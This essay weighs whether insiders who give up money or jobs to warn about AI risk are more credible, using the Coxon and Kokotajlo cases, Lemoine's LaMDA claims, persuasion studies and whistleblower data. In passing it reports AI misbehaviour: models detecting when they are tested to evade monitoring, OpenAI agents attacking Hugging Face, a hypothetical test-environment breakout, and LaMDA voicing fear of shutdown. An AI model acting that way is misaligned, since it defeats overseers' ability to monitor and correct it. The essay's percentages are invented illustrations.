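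Outsiders can't confidently make the same calculation for Saunders or Aschenbrenner, because neither man's total wealth is public. If Aschenbrenner had only modest savings, giving up $1m might have been as large a sacrifice for him as Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo is probably better off for having refused to sign. He kept his equity, and one LessWrong user, quoted by AIWI, recalled that the 85% figure went viral several times and made him "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". Time included him in its 2024 list of influential people in AI. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, and the legal site Lawfare has had him back on its podcast to discuss his policy ideas.

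None of that weakens the evidence of his sincerity unless he foresaw it in April 2024. But insiders who have watched his career since then can foresee similar outcomes for themselves. Suppose another lab threatened someone's $2m in vested equity today. If that person saw a 20% chance of losing it and expected $0.5m in speaking fees, job offers and donations from refusing, the expected loss would be $0.4m, so refusing would be profitable.

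## Was Jacob Coxon believed because of what he gave up?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he gave up his job and shares that would have started to vest two months later. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo, he didn't risk any money he had already earned. Yet by late September his warning on X had more than 170 million views, far more attention than Kokotajlo's sacrifice received.

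### What he claimed and what he had seen

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 through a program for researchers new to AI and specialized in pretraining. He moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

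In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He said that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it but think nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they have to get there first.

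The rest of Coxon's claims were predictions. He expected that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and he told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues said in private. They could have contradicted him, but Evan Hubinger endorsed the warning 83 minutes later, according to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by amuse on X that is hostile to Coxon's cause. Coxon's three years of training models gave him much less authority about what will happen by the end of 2027.

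Coxon never claimed to have caught either company hiding something. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet," according to amuse on X. He worried about what competition would do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes them harder to monitor. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thinks he revealed no secrets and only said in public what AI researchers tell each other, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times.

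### Praise for the sacrifice, complaints about the content

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thought that giving up the shares showed Coxon was "putting his money where his mouth is". She wrote that it also protected him from the charge that he would make millions from Anthropic's IPO while telling others to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

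Forlini mainly complained that the post contained no proof and nothing regulators could act on. Coxon named no project for them to stop and no warning that leaders had ignored. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. David Sacks made a similar point on his podcast.

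Lorenz was right that the thread lacked detail, but it wasn't quite a vaguepost, which leaves readers to guess what has happened. Coxon said plainly what he feared would happen and roughly when. His critics wanted evidence of misconduct, and by his own account he had none to give.

Forlini saw one advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers might find it easier to speak up if they didn't feel they had to prove anything. That is probably true, but insiders who didn't mean what they said would also find it easier.

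### Did a PR firm help him?

Coxon had planned the announcement. The Journal published its story at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so he must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand. Within about 15 minutes, three prominent figures in AI policy, including Kokotajlo, had shared the thread. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread the word. If he had already consulted some of the people who shared the thread, that would explain why they responded so soon.

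Critics on the right claimed that Coxon was a plant whose job was to frighten lawmakers into regulating AI. The Washington Post reported that they had little evidence, according to Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), a blog post that takes its title from Coxon's reply. One of the blog's commenters asked why his sincerity should settle anything, since people in a coordinated campaign can believe in it. The objection is fair, because Coxon's reply addressed only whether he was sincere, not whether he was part of a coordinated campaign.

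On September 24 Pirate Wires, a technology and politics site, alleged more specifically that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that represents the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been working with Coxon on media appearances. Its evidence was two unnamed people and a September 9 email in which the firm tried to book an interview for him. One source also said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement, according to *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum copy of the site's summary.

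The allegation matters mainly because of an answer Coxon gave on Fox News the same day, September 9. Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." He made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, that no organization had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it. But he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, as RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports.

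Coxon's answer to the Post could be true even if Pirate Wires is right, because the email dates from the day after the thread. His answer to Baier is harder to reconcile with the Pirate Wires account. RedState argues that Baier asked about the whole rollout, though Coxon may have understood him to mean the decision to go public. He may also have spoken before the firm reached an arrangement with him. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered the site's requests for comment, and nobody has confirmed the story on the record. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that even the original report doesn't show that he invented his warnings.

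Suppose a reader was 80% sure that Coxon was sincere, odds of 4 to 1, and that after a post like his, half of sincere people and 80% of insincere ones would accept a PR firm's help. Learning that he accepted it should lower the odds to 2.5 to 1, or 71%. A deliberate lie on television would matter more. If 10% of sincere people and 40% of insincere ones would tell it, the reader should drop from 80% to 50%. These rates are invented, but whether his answer to Baier was true probably matters more than whether he had a PR firm's help.

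Critics also dispute how long he worked at Anthropic. Coxon says four months. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes Jordan Schachtel, who claims to have proof that it was less than two, partly from a photograph taken at a conference in July. If Schachtel's unconfirmed claim is true, Coxon left at least four months before he would have received his first shares, not two months before, as is commonly said.

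### Had he believed it all along?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made a different criticism on September 15. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" rather than an ordinary programmer who became alarmed by his work. He says Coxon took jobs at the labs and then chose his moment to speak, with help from a network of allies. Many of those allies belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has devoted a lot of money to preventing an AI catastrophe.

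Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's life before OpenAI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a scholarship of $20,159 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center, whose researcher had accused Coxon of taking part in a PR operation. Goertzel himself calls the figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

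The Journal's profile partly supports him. Coxon read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, while he was still at school. But at OpenAI he wasn't known for strong opinions about safety, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, and he stayed. He does seem to have worried about AI for years, but he probably wasn't an infiltrator, since someone who had joined to reform the labs from within would more likely have chosen safety work.

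If Coxon has worried about AI for as long as Goertzel says, he is more likely to be sincere, since people seldom hold a belief for a decade as a stunt. Goertzel accepts this, and writes that the fear "seems heartfelt". But his argument implies that outsiders can learn less about the labs from Coxon's alarm, because someone who feared AI before he trained a model might have come out just as frightened whatever he saw inside. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* is scathing about the ideas that were popular in Coxon's circle, but adds that their absurdity doesn't show that AI is fine.

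### The OpenAI shares

On November 9 Coxon spoke at Stanford with Rob Reich, a political scientist there. Reich asked why he still held shares in OpenAI, a company he had accused of gambling with people's lives. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." He conceded that giving up the shares would put him on higher moral ground, and said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything, according to NDTV. When Reich kept pressing, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking.

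People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he committed to donating the full value of his shares to AI safety organizations, without saying which ones, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026).

Readers can't judge how much he gave up at Anthropic without knowing the size of his OpenAI stake, which he hasn't disclosed. Suppose his forfeited Anthropic shares were worth $1m. If his OpenAI stake was also worth $1m, he gave up half of what he could have had. If it was worth $10m, he gave up only about an eleventh. The second case is quite possible, because he had spent most of his three years in AI at OpenAI, which investors reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November.

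His blunt answer to Reich is also some evidence that he was sincere, since a man posing as a martyr probably would not have said that he liked money. If he does like money, leaving Anthropic two months before his first shares vested was a bigger sacrifice for him than it would have been for someone indifferent to wealth. The shares were also unusually easy to value, because Anthropic had already filed for an IPO. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested around the day before the Stanford event. Anthropic went public less than two weeks later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion, though a lockup would probably have stopped him from selling for some months.

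In signaling theory, keeping his OpenAI shares made Coxon's warning costlier and therefore more credible. He had attacked OpenAI by name and asked for a slowdown that could reduce its value, so each person he persuaded might cost him money. Critics who think that alarm advertises AI would say he was promoting his own stock. To most people, though, keeping the shares looked like hypocrisy.

The promised donation is weaker evidence than the resignation. Coxon made the promise only after a week in which refusing had become embarrassing, and that embarrassment could have led an insincere person to promise the same thing. AFP reported a commitment but no transfer, and an irrevocable gift would be stronger evidence. He also told AFP that he plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety research. Nothing suggests that he plans to donate to his future employer, but nobody can rule it out until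 he names the recipients.

Coxon has since told Reich that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research than by resigning, and that he might even go back to a lab. A person who can go back has lost less than one whose career is over, but in September Coxon may not have expected to have that option.

### What he still can't say

On November 13, five days before Anthropic set the price of its shares, Coxon gave a more specific reason for leaving. He wrote that a slide in the company's presentation to investors showed a major factor in his decision. The slide plotted Anthropic's "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, and successive multipliers compound.

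Coxon argued that the line showed efficiency improving faster and faster, and that Anthropic could already retrain its Mythos model with a fraction of the original computing power. He called for a pause the following year in developing the most advanced models. He said he wished he could discuss the absolute numbers but would not break his confidentiality agreement, according to Infobae.

Outsiders can't do much with the slide because its vertical axis has no figures. According to a footnote, the points are internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content. Thariq, who worked on Anthropic's coding product until October, replied that such wording is standard legal text and that people should take the chart seriously. Anthropic didn't comment, and the site ORIENS could not independently confirm where the slide came from.

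The episode gives Coxon a partial defense against Lorenz and Forlini. In September he may have had a concrete reason that he was not free to mention until investors had seen the slide. But this defense depends on his own account of his motives, given two months later. In September he told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of monitoring becoming harder and pressure to win. The two explanations are reasonably consistent, since faster progress makes both problems worse.

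### What experiments predict

Psychologists have tested whether people trust speakers more when a statement goes against the speaker's interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), students read a newspaper interview about how much power the courts should have. The speaker was either a respected official or a convicted drug dealer called Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. Readers moved slightly away from Napolitano's view when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

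Napolitano gave up nothing by stating his opinion. Readers believed him because they expected a criminal to want the opposite. An insider can benefit from the same effect without giving up any shares, as long as the audience agrees on what the insider would normally want to say.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, studied why this happens. Students read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more if they believed the candidate had a business background, or was addressing the company's supporters, than if they believed he was an environmentalist talking to environmentalists. The researchers distinguished two biases an audience can suspect. Knowledge bias means the speaker's background has distorted his view of the facts, and reporting bias means he knows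 the facts but shades what he says.

Coxon faced both suspicions. The stories about a PR firm and a planted activist are accusations of reporting bias, and Goertzel accuses him of knowledge bias in his essay. The experiment predicts that his biography would matter a great deal. Readers who first heard of him as an ordinary pretraining researcher had no reason to expect his warning and should have found it convincing, while those who first heard of him as a product of effective altruism would have expected it and should have discounted it. Critics therefore had good reason to publicize his past, and supporters to stress his job.

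Kraft-Todd, Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, studied people who act on their own advice. They examined a campaign to install solar panels on homes in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents. Volunteer organizers who had panels installed on their own homes through the program recruited 62.8% more households than those who didn't.

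The organizers had chosen whether to install panels, so those who did may have been better recruiters anyway. The researchers therefore ran three randomized survey experiments, in which 1,805 participants read about an organizer who either had or hadn't installed panels. The difference appeared again, and the results suggested that participants took the installation as a sign that the organizer really believed in solar power. These are the closest of the experiments to Coxon's resignation. He urged researchers at the labs to think hard about whether to take part in the next stage, and he had stopped taking part himself. His colleagues should find that more persuasive than the same advice from Hubinger, who stayed.

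Attari, Krantz and Weber tested the opposite case, an adviser who doesn't follow the advice, in *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016). In two large online surveys, participants read about a climate researcher who urged people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transportation. If the researcher had a large carbon footprint, participants found the researcher much less credible and were less willing to cut their own energy use. In a 2019 follow-up, the same team found that communicators with large footprints regained much of their credibility if they reformed.

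Coxon's OpenAI shares are comparable to a climate communicator's carbon footprint. The 2016 surveys suggest that his answer at Stanford damaged his credibility, even though it had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and the 2019 follow-up suggests that his pledge repaired some of the damage. The pledge probably helped him less than reform helped the communicators in the follow-up, because they had already changed their behavior and he has only promised to.

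All four teams told participants about the speaker's interests and behavior, and participants had no reason to doubt it. Coxon's audience had to choose between rival accounts of his motives, often from people with a stake in AI policy. The experiments also measured how much speakers influenced people, which doesn't show whether the speakers were right.

### The sacrifice or the moment?

The forfeited shares can't explain why Coxon's thread spread so fast, because hardly anyone knew about them at first. The published thread didn't mention equity, and Axios broke the news of the forfeited shares 23 hours after he posted it. By then the thread had more than 115 million views, about two-thirds of the 170 million it reached later that month. Readers did know from his first line that he had quit his job, which is itself a sacrifice. News of the shares could only strengthen the case for people already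 paying attention, as it did for Forlini.

Viewing the thread doesn't mean believing it, and some of those people saw it because someone was mocking it. Other evidence of his influence has the same problem. Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in a letter inviting colleagues to a private briefing on AI, but Sanders may well have agreed with the warning before he read it.

The timing was also unusually favorable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and reports on the attack appeared less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. Forlini thinks the attack gave the public a tangible example of AI going wrong, at a time when people were also worried about jobs and data centers. Coxon called the attack a warning shot in his thread. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published his own concerns the same week.

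Other departures offer only a rough comparison. Joe Benton, who was on the same British team as Coxon at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He later wrote on X that "we may not survive" the race to build machines much smarter than people. Another safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in the year to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger. Neither departure caused nearly as much alarm. But both people worked on safety, so their fears would have surprised fewer people, and Benton had a new job to go to. As far as has been reported, neither had an exclusive interview timed to appear with the announcement.

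Kokotajlo's case supports the same conclusion. In 2024 he was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. His story led OpenAI to change its contracts, but it didn't lead the heads of rival labs to call for a slower pace. If the size of the sacrifice had decided how widely people listened, his warning would have been the best remembered.

A researcher could still measure the effect of the shares by showing Coxon's thread to people who have never seen it and telling a random half what he gave up. But the result would hold only for an audience that already knows about the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can now find out how people would have received the thread in June.

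## Does a higher cost make a warning more likely to be true?

Jacob Coxon's thread persuaded many people, but neither that nor the shares he gave up shows he was right. A sacrifice makes it more likely that a speaker means the warning, and people who mean a warning may be right more often than people who don't. Unless both are true, outsiders can't learn anything about the danger from the sacrifice.

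### From sincere to accurate

Of the same 100 insiders as before, 30 would mean their warning. Suppose that 30% of sincere warnings and 10% of insincere ones are true. An insincere warning can be true by luck, or because somebody with a grudge has found a real fault. If insiders lose nothing by speaking and all of them speak, 9 of the 30 sincere warnings and 7 of the 70 insincere ones are true, so a reader should think any one warning is 16% likely to be true.

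In the earlier example, a cost that deterred most insincere speakers raised the chance that a speaker was sincere to 81%. Sincere warnings there are true 30% of the time and insincere ones 10%, so the warning is true with a probability of 0.81 × 30% + 0.19 × 10%, or 26%. If readers were certain that the speaker was sincere, the probability would be 30%. A sacrifice ten times as large couldn't raise it further, because a sacrifice can only show that the speaker is sincere.

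In that example, the likelihood ratio was 10 for sincerity but is only about 1.9 for truth, because 24% of the true warnings and 13% of the false ones would still be made at that cost. Complete proof of sincerity would raise the ratio for truth to 2.25.

How much the cost matters depends on the kind of claim. All the accuracy rates below are invented.

| Claim | Sincere speakers right | Insincere speakers right | True if speaking is free | True if speaking is costly |
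|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event the speaker saw | 90% | 10% | 34% | 75% |
| The example above | 30% | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| A distant forecast | 12% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

Someone who says that a manager canceled a safety test in front of them almost certainly knows whether it happened. An honest report is therefore nearly always right, so evidence of honesty is very useful. Proof of honesty hardly helps with predictions of when AI might cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows, and an honest forecaster is hardly more accurate than a dishonest one. Coxon's report of his colleagues' private fears belongs near the top of the table, and his predictions much nearer the bottom.

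### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine lost his job over a claim that specialists rejected. He was a Google software engineer testing an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA for bias, and after exchanging thousands of messages with it, he concluded that it was sentient. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and fired him in July for violating its employment and data security policies, according to CNN (2022). He had reportedly worked there for seven years.

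Google fired Lemoine after he chose to publish conversations with an unreleased product, and he could have guessed how the company would respond. He told TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI* that the public depends on engineers "choosing to put their careers on the line". He seems to have been sincere, since he still believed that some AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him again, after chatbots had become a huge business.

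Lemoine's evidence was what LaMDA wrote. *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, his confidential memo for colleagues, consists mostly of an interview that he and an unnamed collaborator conducted in March 2022. Near the start, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." He later told LaMDA that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. The memo marks many of the questions as edited, including the one about sentience.

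A chatbot like LaMDA learns from human writing and produces replies that fit the conversation so far. If someone discussing its inner life asks what it fears, it will probably produce something like the answer Lemoine got, a "very deep fear of being turned off", whether or not it feels anything. The likelihood ratio of such a reply is therefore close to 1, and thousands of similar replies add little evidence that it has feelings.

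The transcript also gave Lemoine a reason to distrust LaMDA's statements about itself. He had noticed that it often described things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom, and when he asked about this, the reply was that it was trying to empathize. So he knew LaMDA produced false statements about its own life, but he accepted its statements about its feelings. When he asked how anyone could verify those feelings, the reply was to look for the variables in its code that kept track of emotions. Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA was a network with billions of numerical weights, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in them.

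Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes two critics of Lemoine's claims. AI researcher Margaret Mitchell wrote that systems like LaMDA don't develop intentions and are "modeling how people express communicative intent in the form of text strings". Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claims "nonsense on stilts". ZDNet's *Sentient?* reviews the transcript of about 5,000 words and concludes that LaMDA came across as a typical chatbot.

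Google said in a statement that the claim was "wholly unfounded" and that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, but not that all 11 had looked for sentience. Google was also judging its own product. Lemoine says he asked the head of the team that assessed his claim what evidence would convince her, and that she answered, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." If his account is right, Google would have rejected the claim whatever he had found, so the rejection is weak evidence that he was wrong. Mitchell's opinion is more informative because Google had fired her too, which gave her little reason to take its side.

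Lemoine's evidence didn't support his claim that LaMDA was sentient, and losing his job didn't make it any stronger. Nobody has proved that LaMDA felt nothing, and he is right that scientists have no agreed definition of sentience. He conceded in his memo that "we can't answer that question definitively", and after his firing he described the claim as a working hypothesis with inconclusive evidence. A speaker's sacrifice is useful to readers mainly while the evidence is hidden, as a hint of how good it might be. Here anyone can read the transcript and judge most of the case directly, so readers have little reason to consider what Lemoine gave up.

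### Who pays the most?

The 26% figure is based on the assumption that sincere insiders who give something up to speak out are right as often as sincere insiders who keep quiet. They may be right more often or less often, depending on why they are willing to make that sacrifice.

Suppose that 15 of the 30 sincere insiders became alarmed because of something they saw at work, and that 45% of their warnings are true. The other 15 were alarmed before they were hired, and 15% of their warnings are true. The average is still 30%. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second speak at a cost, 12 sincere people speak, as before, but a warning is now 32% likely to be true. If instead 20% of the first group and 60% of the second speak, the number of speakers and the cost are the same, but a warning is only 20% likely to be true, not much better than the 16% for warnings that cost nothing to give.

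The hopeful view that the people who know the most will give up the most is plausible. An engineer who has watched a model break out of a test environment has a stronger reason to give up shares than one who has only read about it. But three other kinds of people are also likely to make such sacrifices.

Some insiders are more confident than their colleagues. Suppose 1,000 employees see the same ambiguous test results, which a careful reader would take to mean a 5% risk of disaster. If one in a hundred puts the risk above 50%, ten people may feel obliged to resign. The public then hears from ten sincere, well-informed people who all overestimated the risk. The more people a company employs, the more of these resignations outsiders should expect, even if nothing is wrong.

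Other insiders were committed to an opinion beforehand. Lemoine, for example, identified as a Christian mystic, and TechTarget reports that he based his idea that LaMDA was a living being on his spiritual beliefs. People with stronger beliefs also don't necessarily lose more. Lemoine said his collaborator saw more going on inside older chatbots than he did, but the collaborator remained anonymous while Lemoine lost his job.

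Rich insiders can also more easily afford to resign. If two equally worried engineers work on the same team and one has already sold $5m in shares from a previous job, that engineer is more likely to resign, so the resignation reflects wealth as much as any evidence.

Outsiders can look for signs that distinguish these groups.

| Who pays | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| People with the best evidence | Departures follow particular internal events, mostly among staff who had access to them |
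| The most confident | Earlier predictions were also extreme and often failed, and colleagues who saw the same results are much calmer |
| The committed | They gave the same warning, for the same reasons, before they joined |
| The richest | The loss is a small part of their wealth, and poorer colleagues who agree with them stay |

Old posts and essays are the easiest of these to check. Coxon fits two rows. His early reading about AI risk suggests prior commitment, but it didn't keep him from training models for three years. He changed his mind in 2026, possibly because of something he saw. His OpenAI shares would also have made leaving easier.

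A lab could provide better evidence by asking employees how worried they are when they join and again a year later. If worry grew fastest among those who run the most sensitive tests, what they saw would be the most likely reason. Samuel Marks's remark about senior staff can't show this, because it compares people at a single moment.

### Why sincere people stay

Many people who sincerely think AI might kill everyone have reasons to stay at a lab, though critics sometimes argue that anyone who really believed this would quit. A safety researcher may think that he can make the next model less dangerous, that his replacement would care less, or that he will learn of trouble sooner from the inside. He may also think that his own lab is more careful than its rivals.

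Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite his alarm, and Coxon's original thread didn't insist that researchers leave. Forlini quotes Coxon's appeal, which gives them the option to "take this moment to call for different conditions". Current employees are better placed than anyone to do that.

Suppose that 3% of deeply worried insiders resign each year, and 0.3% of the others resign while claiming to be worried. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular employee is deeply worried should lower that estimate only to 29% on learning that the employee didn't resign that year. Staying is very weak evidence that someone isn't worried, because few people resign even when they are.

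An employee who stays mostly for the salary can say that he is staying for influence, and may come to believe it. Making the claim requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't help readers judge his motives. They would learn more from what he does with the influence, such as objecting to a release or refusing to work on a project, though outsiders rarely hear about such actions.

### What workplace hotlines show

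Nobody has a large collection of AI warnings that have turned out to be true or false. The closest evidence comes from the hotlines and web forms that companies provide for reporting misconduct. Employees can usually report anonymously, and giving a name is costly for those who fear retaliation. Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler predicts that anonymous reporting will keep increasing, partly because of that fear.

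NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, counts a report as substantiated if investigators found it correct or partly correct. In the median organization, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. The odds of substantiation are therefore about 1.9 times as high for named reports as for anonymous ones. The overall median was 44%, so learning that a reporter gave a name should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a report is substantiated by only about six percentage points.

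Even that gap may not come from the cost, because people choose anonymity more often for some kinds of complaint than others. Investigators substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, and only 7% of those reports were anonymous. They substantiated 32% of discrimination reports, 40% of which were anonymous. A threat is usually easier to confirm than a biased decision, whoever reports it.

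Named reporters are also easier to question. Only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up, so investigators often could not ask for a date or a document. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, but a report with barely enough information to be included may still go unsubstantiated because it has too little.

Recipients may also take a report less seriously when it is anonymous. *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010) describes research with practicing members of corporate audit committees. They often did nothing about an anonymous allegation, even of a very serious accounting breach, but devoted significant resources to an identical allegation from a named person. An allegation that nobody investigates properly is unlikely to be confirmed.

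NAVEX's figures for the different ways of reporting fit the idea of cost only in part.

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Other, usually in person | 3% | 60% |

Investigators most often confirm reports that employees make to a manager in person, which also carry the greatest personal risk. But they confirm web reports slightly more often than hotline calls, even though web reports are far more often anonymous. If giving a name were what mattered, they would confirm hotline calls more often.

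Other research suggests that what a reporter stands to gain also matters. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarizes Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of more than 2 million reports to over 1,000 public American companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports, in which employees passed on something they had heard or found, than firsthand ones. Stubben and Welch suggest that people seldom bother to make petty complaints on someone else's behalf. Firsthand reporters often want something for themselves, such as a manager's punishment or a promotion. This lowers their net cost of reporting, and a financial reward would lower it further.

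Firsthand reports also contained more detail, according to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019), but managers confirmed them less often. Detail alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, especially when it comes from someone describing a personal grievance.

In all these studies, the company decides whether a report is true. In the experiments in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) found that managers prefer secondhand reports because they suspect firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest. Some of the gap therefore reflects what managers believe about reporters. Companies have a stronger motive to doubt reports of retaliation than other complaints, because the accused is often a manager and the employer might have to pay. They substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports.

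Reports that carry little personal risk can still be useful in large numbers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarizes an early version of another study, in which Stubben and Welch examined the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of these systems was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the reports may not have prevented the lawsuits. But if internal reports were mostly noise, there would be little reason to expect companies that received more of them to do better.

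### Why a forecast of catastrophe is different

A typical hotline report concerns something that has already happened. In NAVEX's data, the median report arrives eight days after the incident and the median case closes 28 days later, which gives investigators time to read the emails, check the accounts and interview the people who were there. Reports of imminent threats concern the future, but usually only the next few hours or days, and they tend to rest on something somebody has said or done.

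We have no past cases to show how often forecasts of human extinction come true, and nobody would survive to record one that did. The hotline data therefore applies to claims in the first row of the table, where an honest speaker usually knows the answer, and helps very little in judging claims in the last row.

Investigators failed to confirm about half of the reports from employees who gave their names, although those reports concerned recent events at their own workplaces. Some of the unconfirmed reports were surely true, but the confirmation rate may still suggest a rough upper limit on how often named AI lab insiders are right about the next decade. It would be surprising if their forecasts were right more often than employees' reports of recent events.

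The data is more relevant to insiders who report specific events at AI labs. An employee's claim that managers skipped a required evaluation in March is much like an ordinary compliance report, and outsiders can reasonably expect it to be true about as often, provided that someone other than the lab investigates.

### Details, confirmation and agreement

A reader can compare a sacrifice with other signs that a warning is true by using likelihood ratios, this time for truth instead of sincerity. The table starts from the 16% for a free warning. The cost row comes from the earlier example, and the other rates are guesses.

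| What a reader learns | How often if the warning is true | How often if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 16% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker paid a high price | 24% | 13% | 1.9 | 26% |
| The speaker gave details that nobody can check | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 19% |
| The speaker gave details that others could check | 60% | 15% | 4 | 43% |
| Another insider agrees independently | 40% | 20% | 2 | 28% |
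| Three other insiders agree independently | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8 | 60% |
| An outsider checks the claim and confirms it | 80% | 4% | 20 | 79% |

Details are better evidence than a sacrifice only if a false one could get the speaker into trouble. Lemoine provided thousands of words of detail about LaMDA's feelings, but none of it could have exposed him as wrong. He also told TechTarget that emotional manipulation had made LaMDA do things its developers hadn't believed possible. A colleague with access could have tested that claim the same afternoon, without knowing whether Lemoine was sincere, mystical or about to lose his job.

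Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no proof makes sense for the same reason. One email in which leaders dismissed signs of danger would have been stronger evidence of recklessness than the shares he gave up, if the lab didn't dispute that it was real. But publishing it could have breached his confidentiality agreement, so not producing one counts less against him than it would against someone free to publish.

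Confirmation by an outsider matters more than anything else in the table. A confirmed free warning is 79% likely to be true, compared with 26% for an unchecked costly one. If the confirmed warning was also costly, the figure rises only to 88%. If someone competent checks a costly warning and can't confirm it, the chance that it is true falls to about 7%, well below that of an unchecked free warning.

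A sacrifice matters most when an insider reports something that he certainly knows but that left no record, such as a conversation with an executive. Whether to believe him then depends almost entirely on whether he is honest. With the rates in the first row of the table of claims, a costly statement has a likelihood ratio of 5.8, compared with 4 for checkable details.

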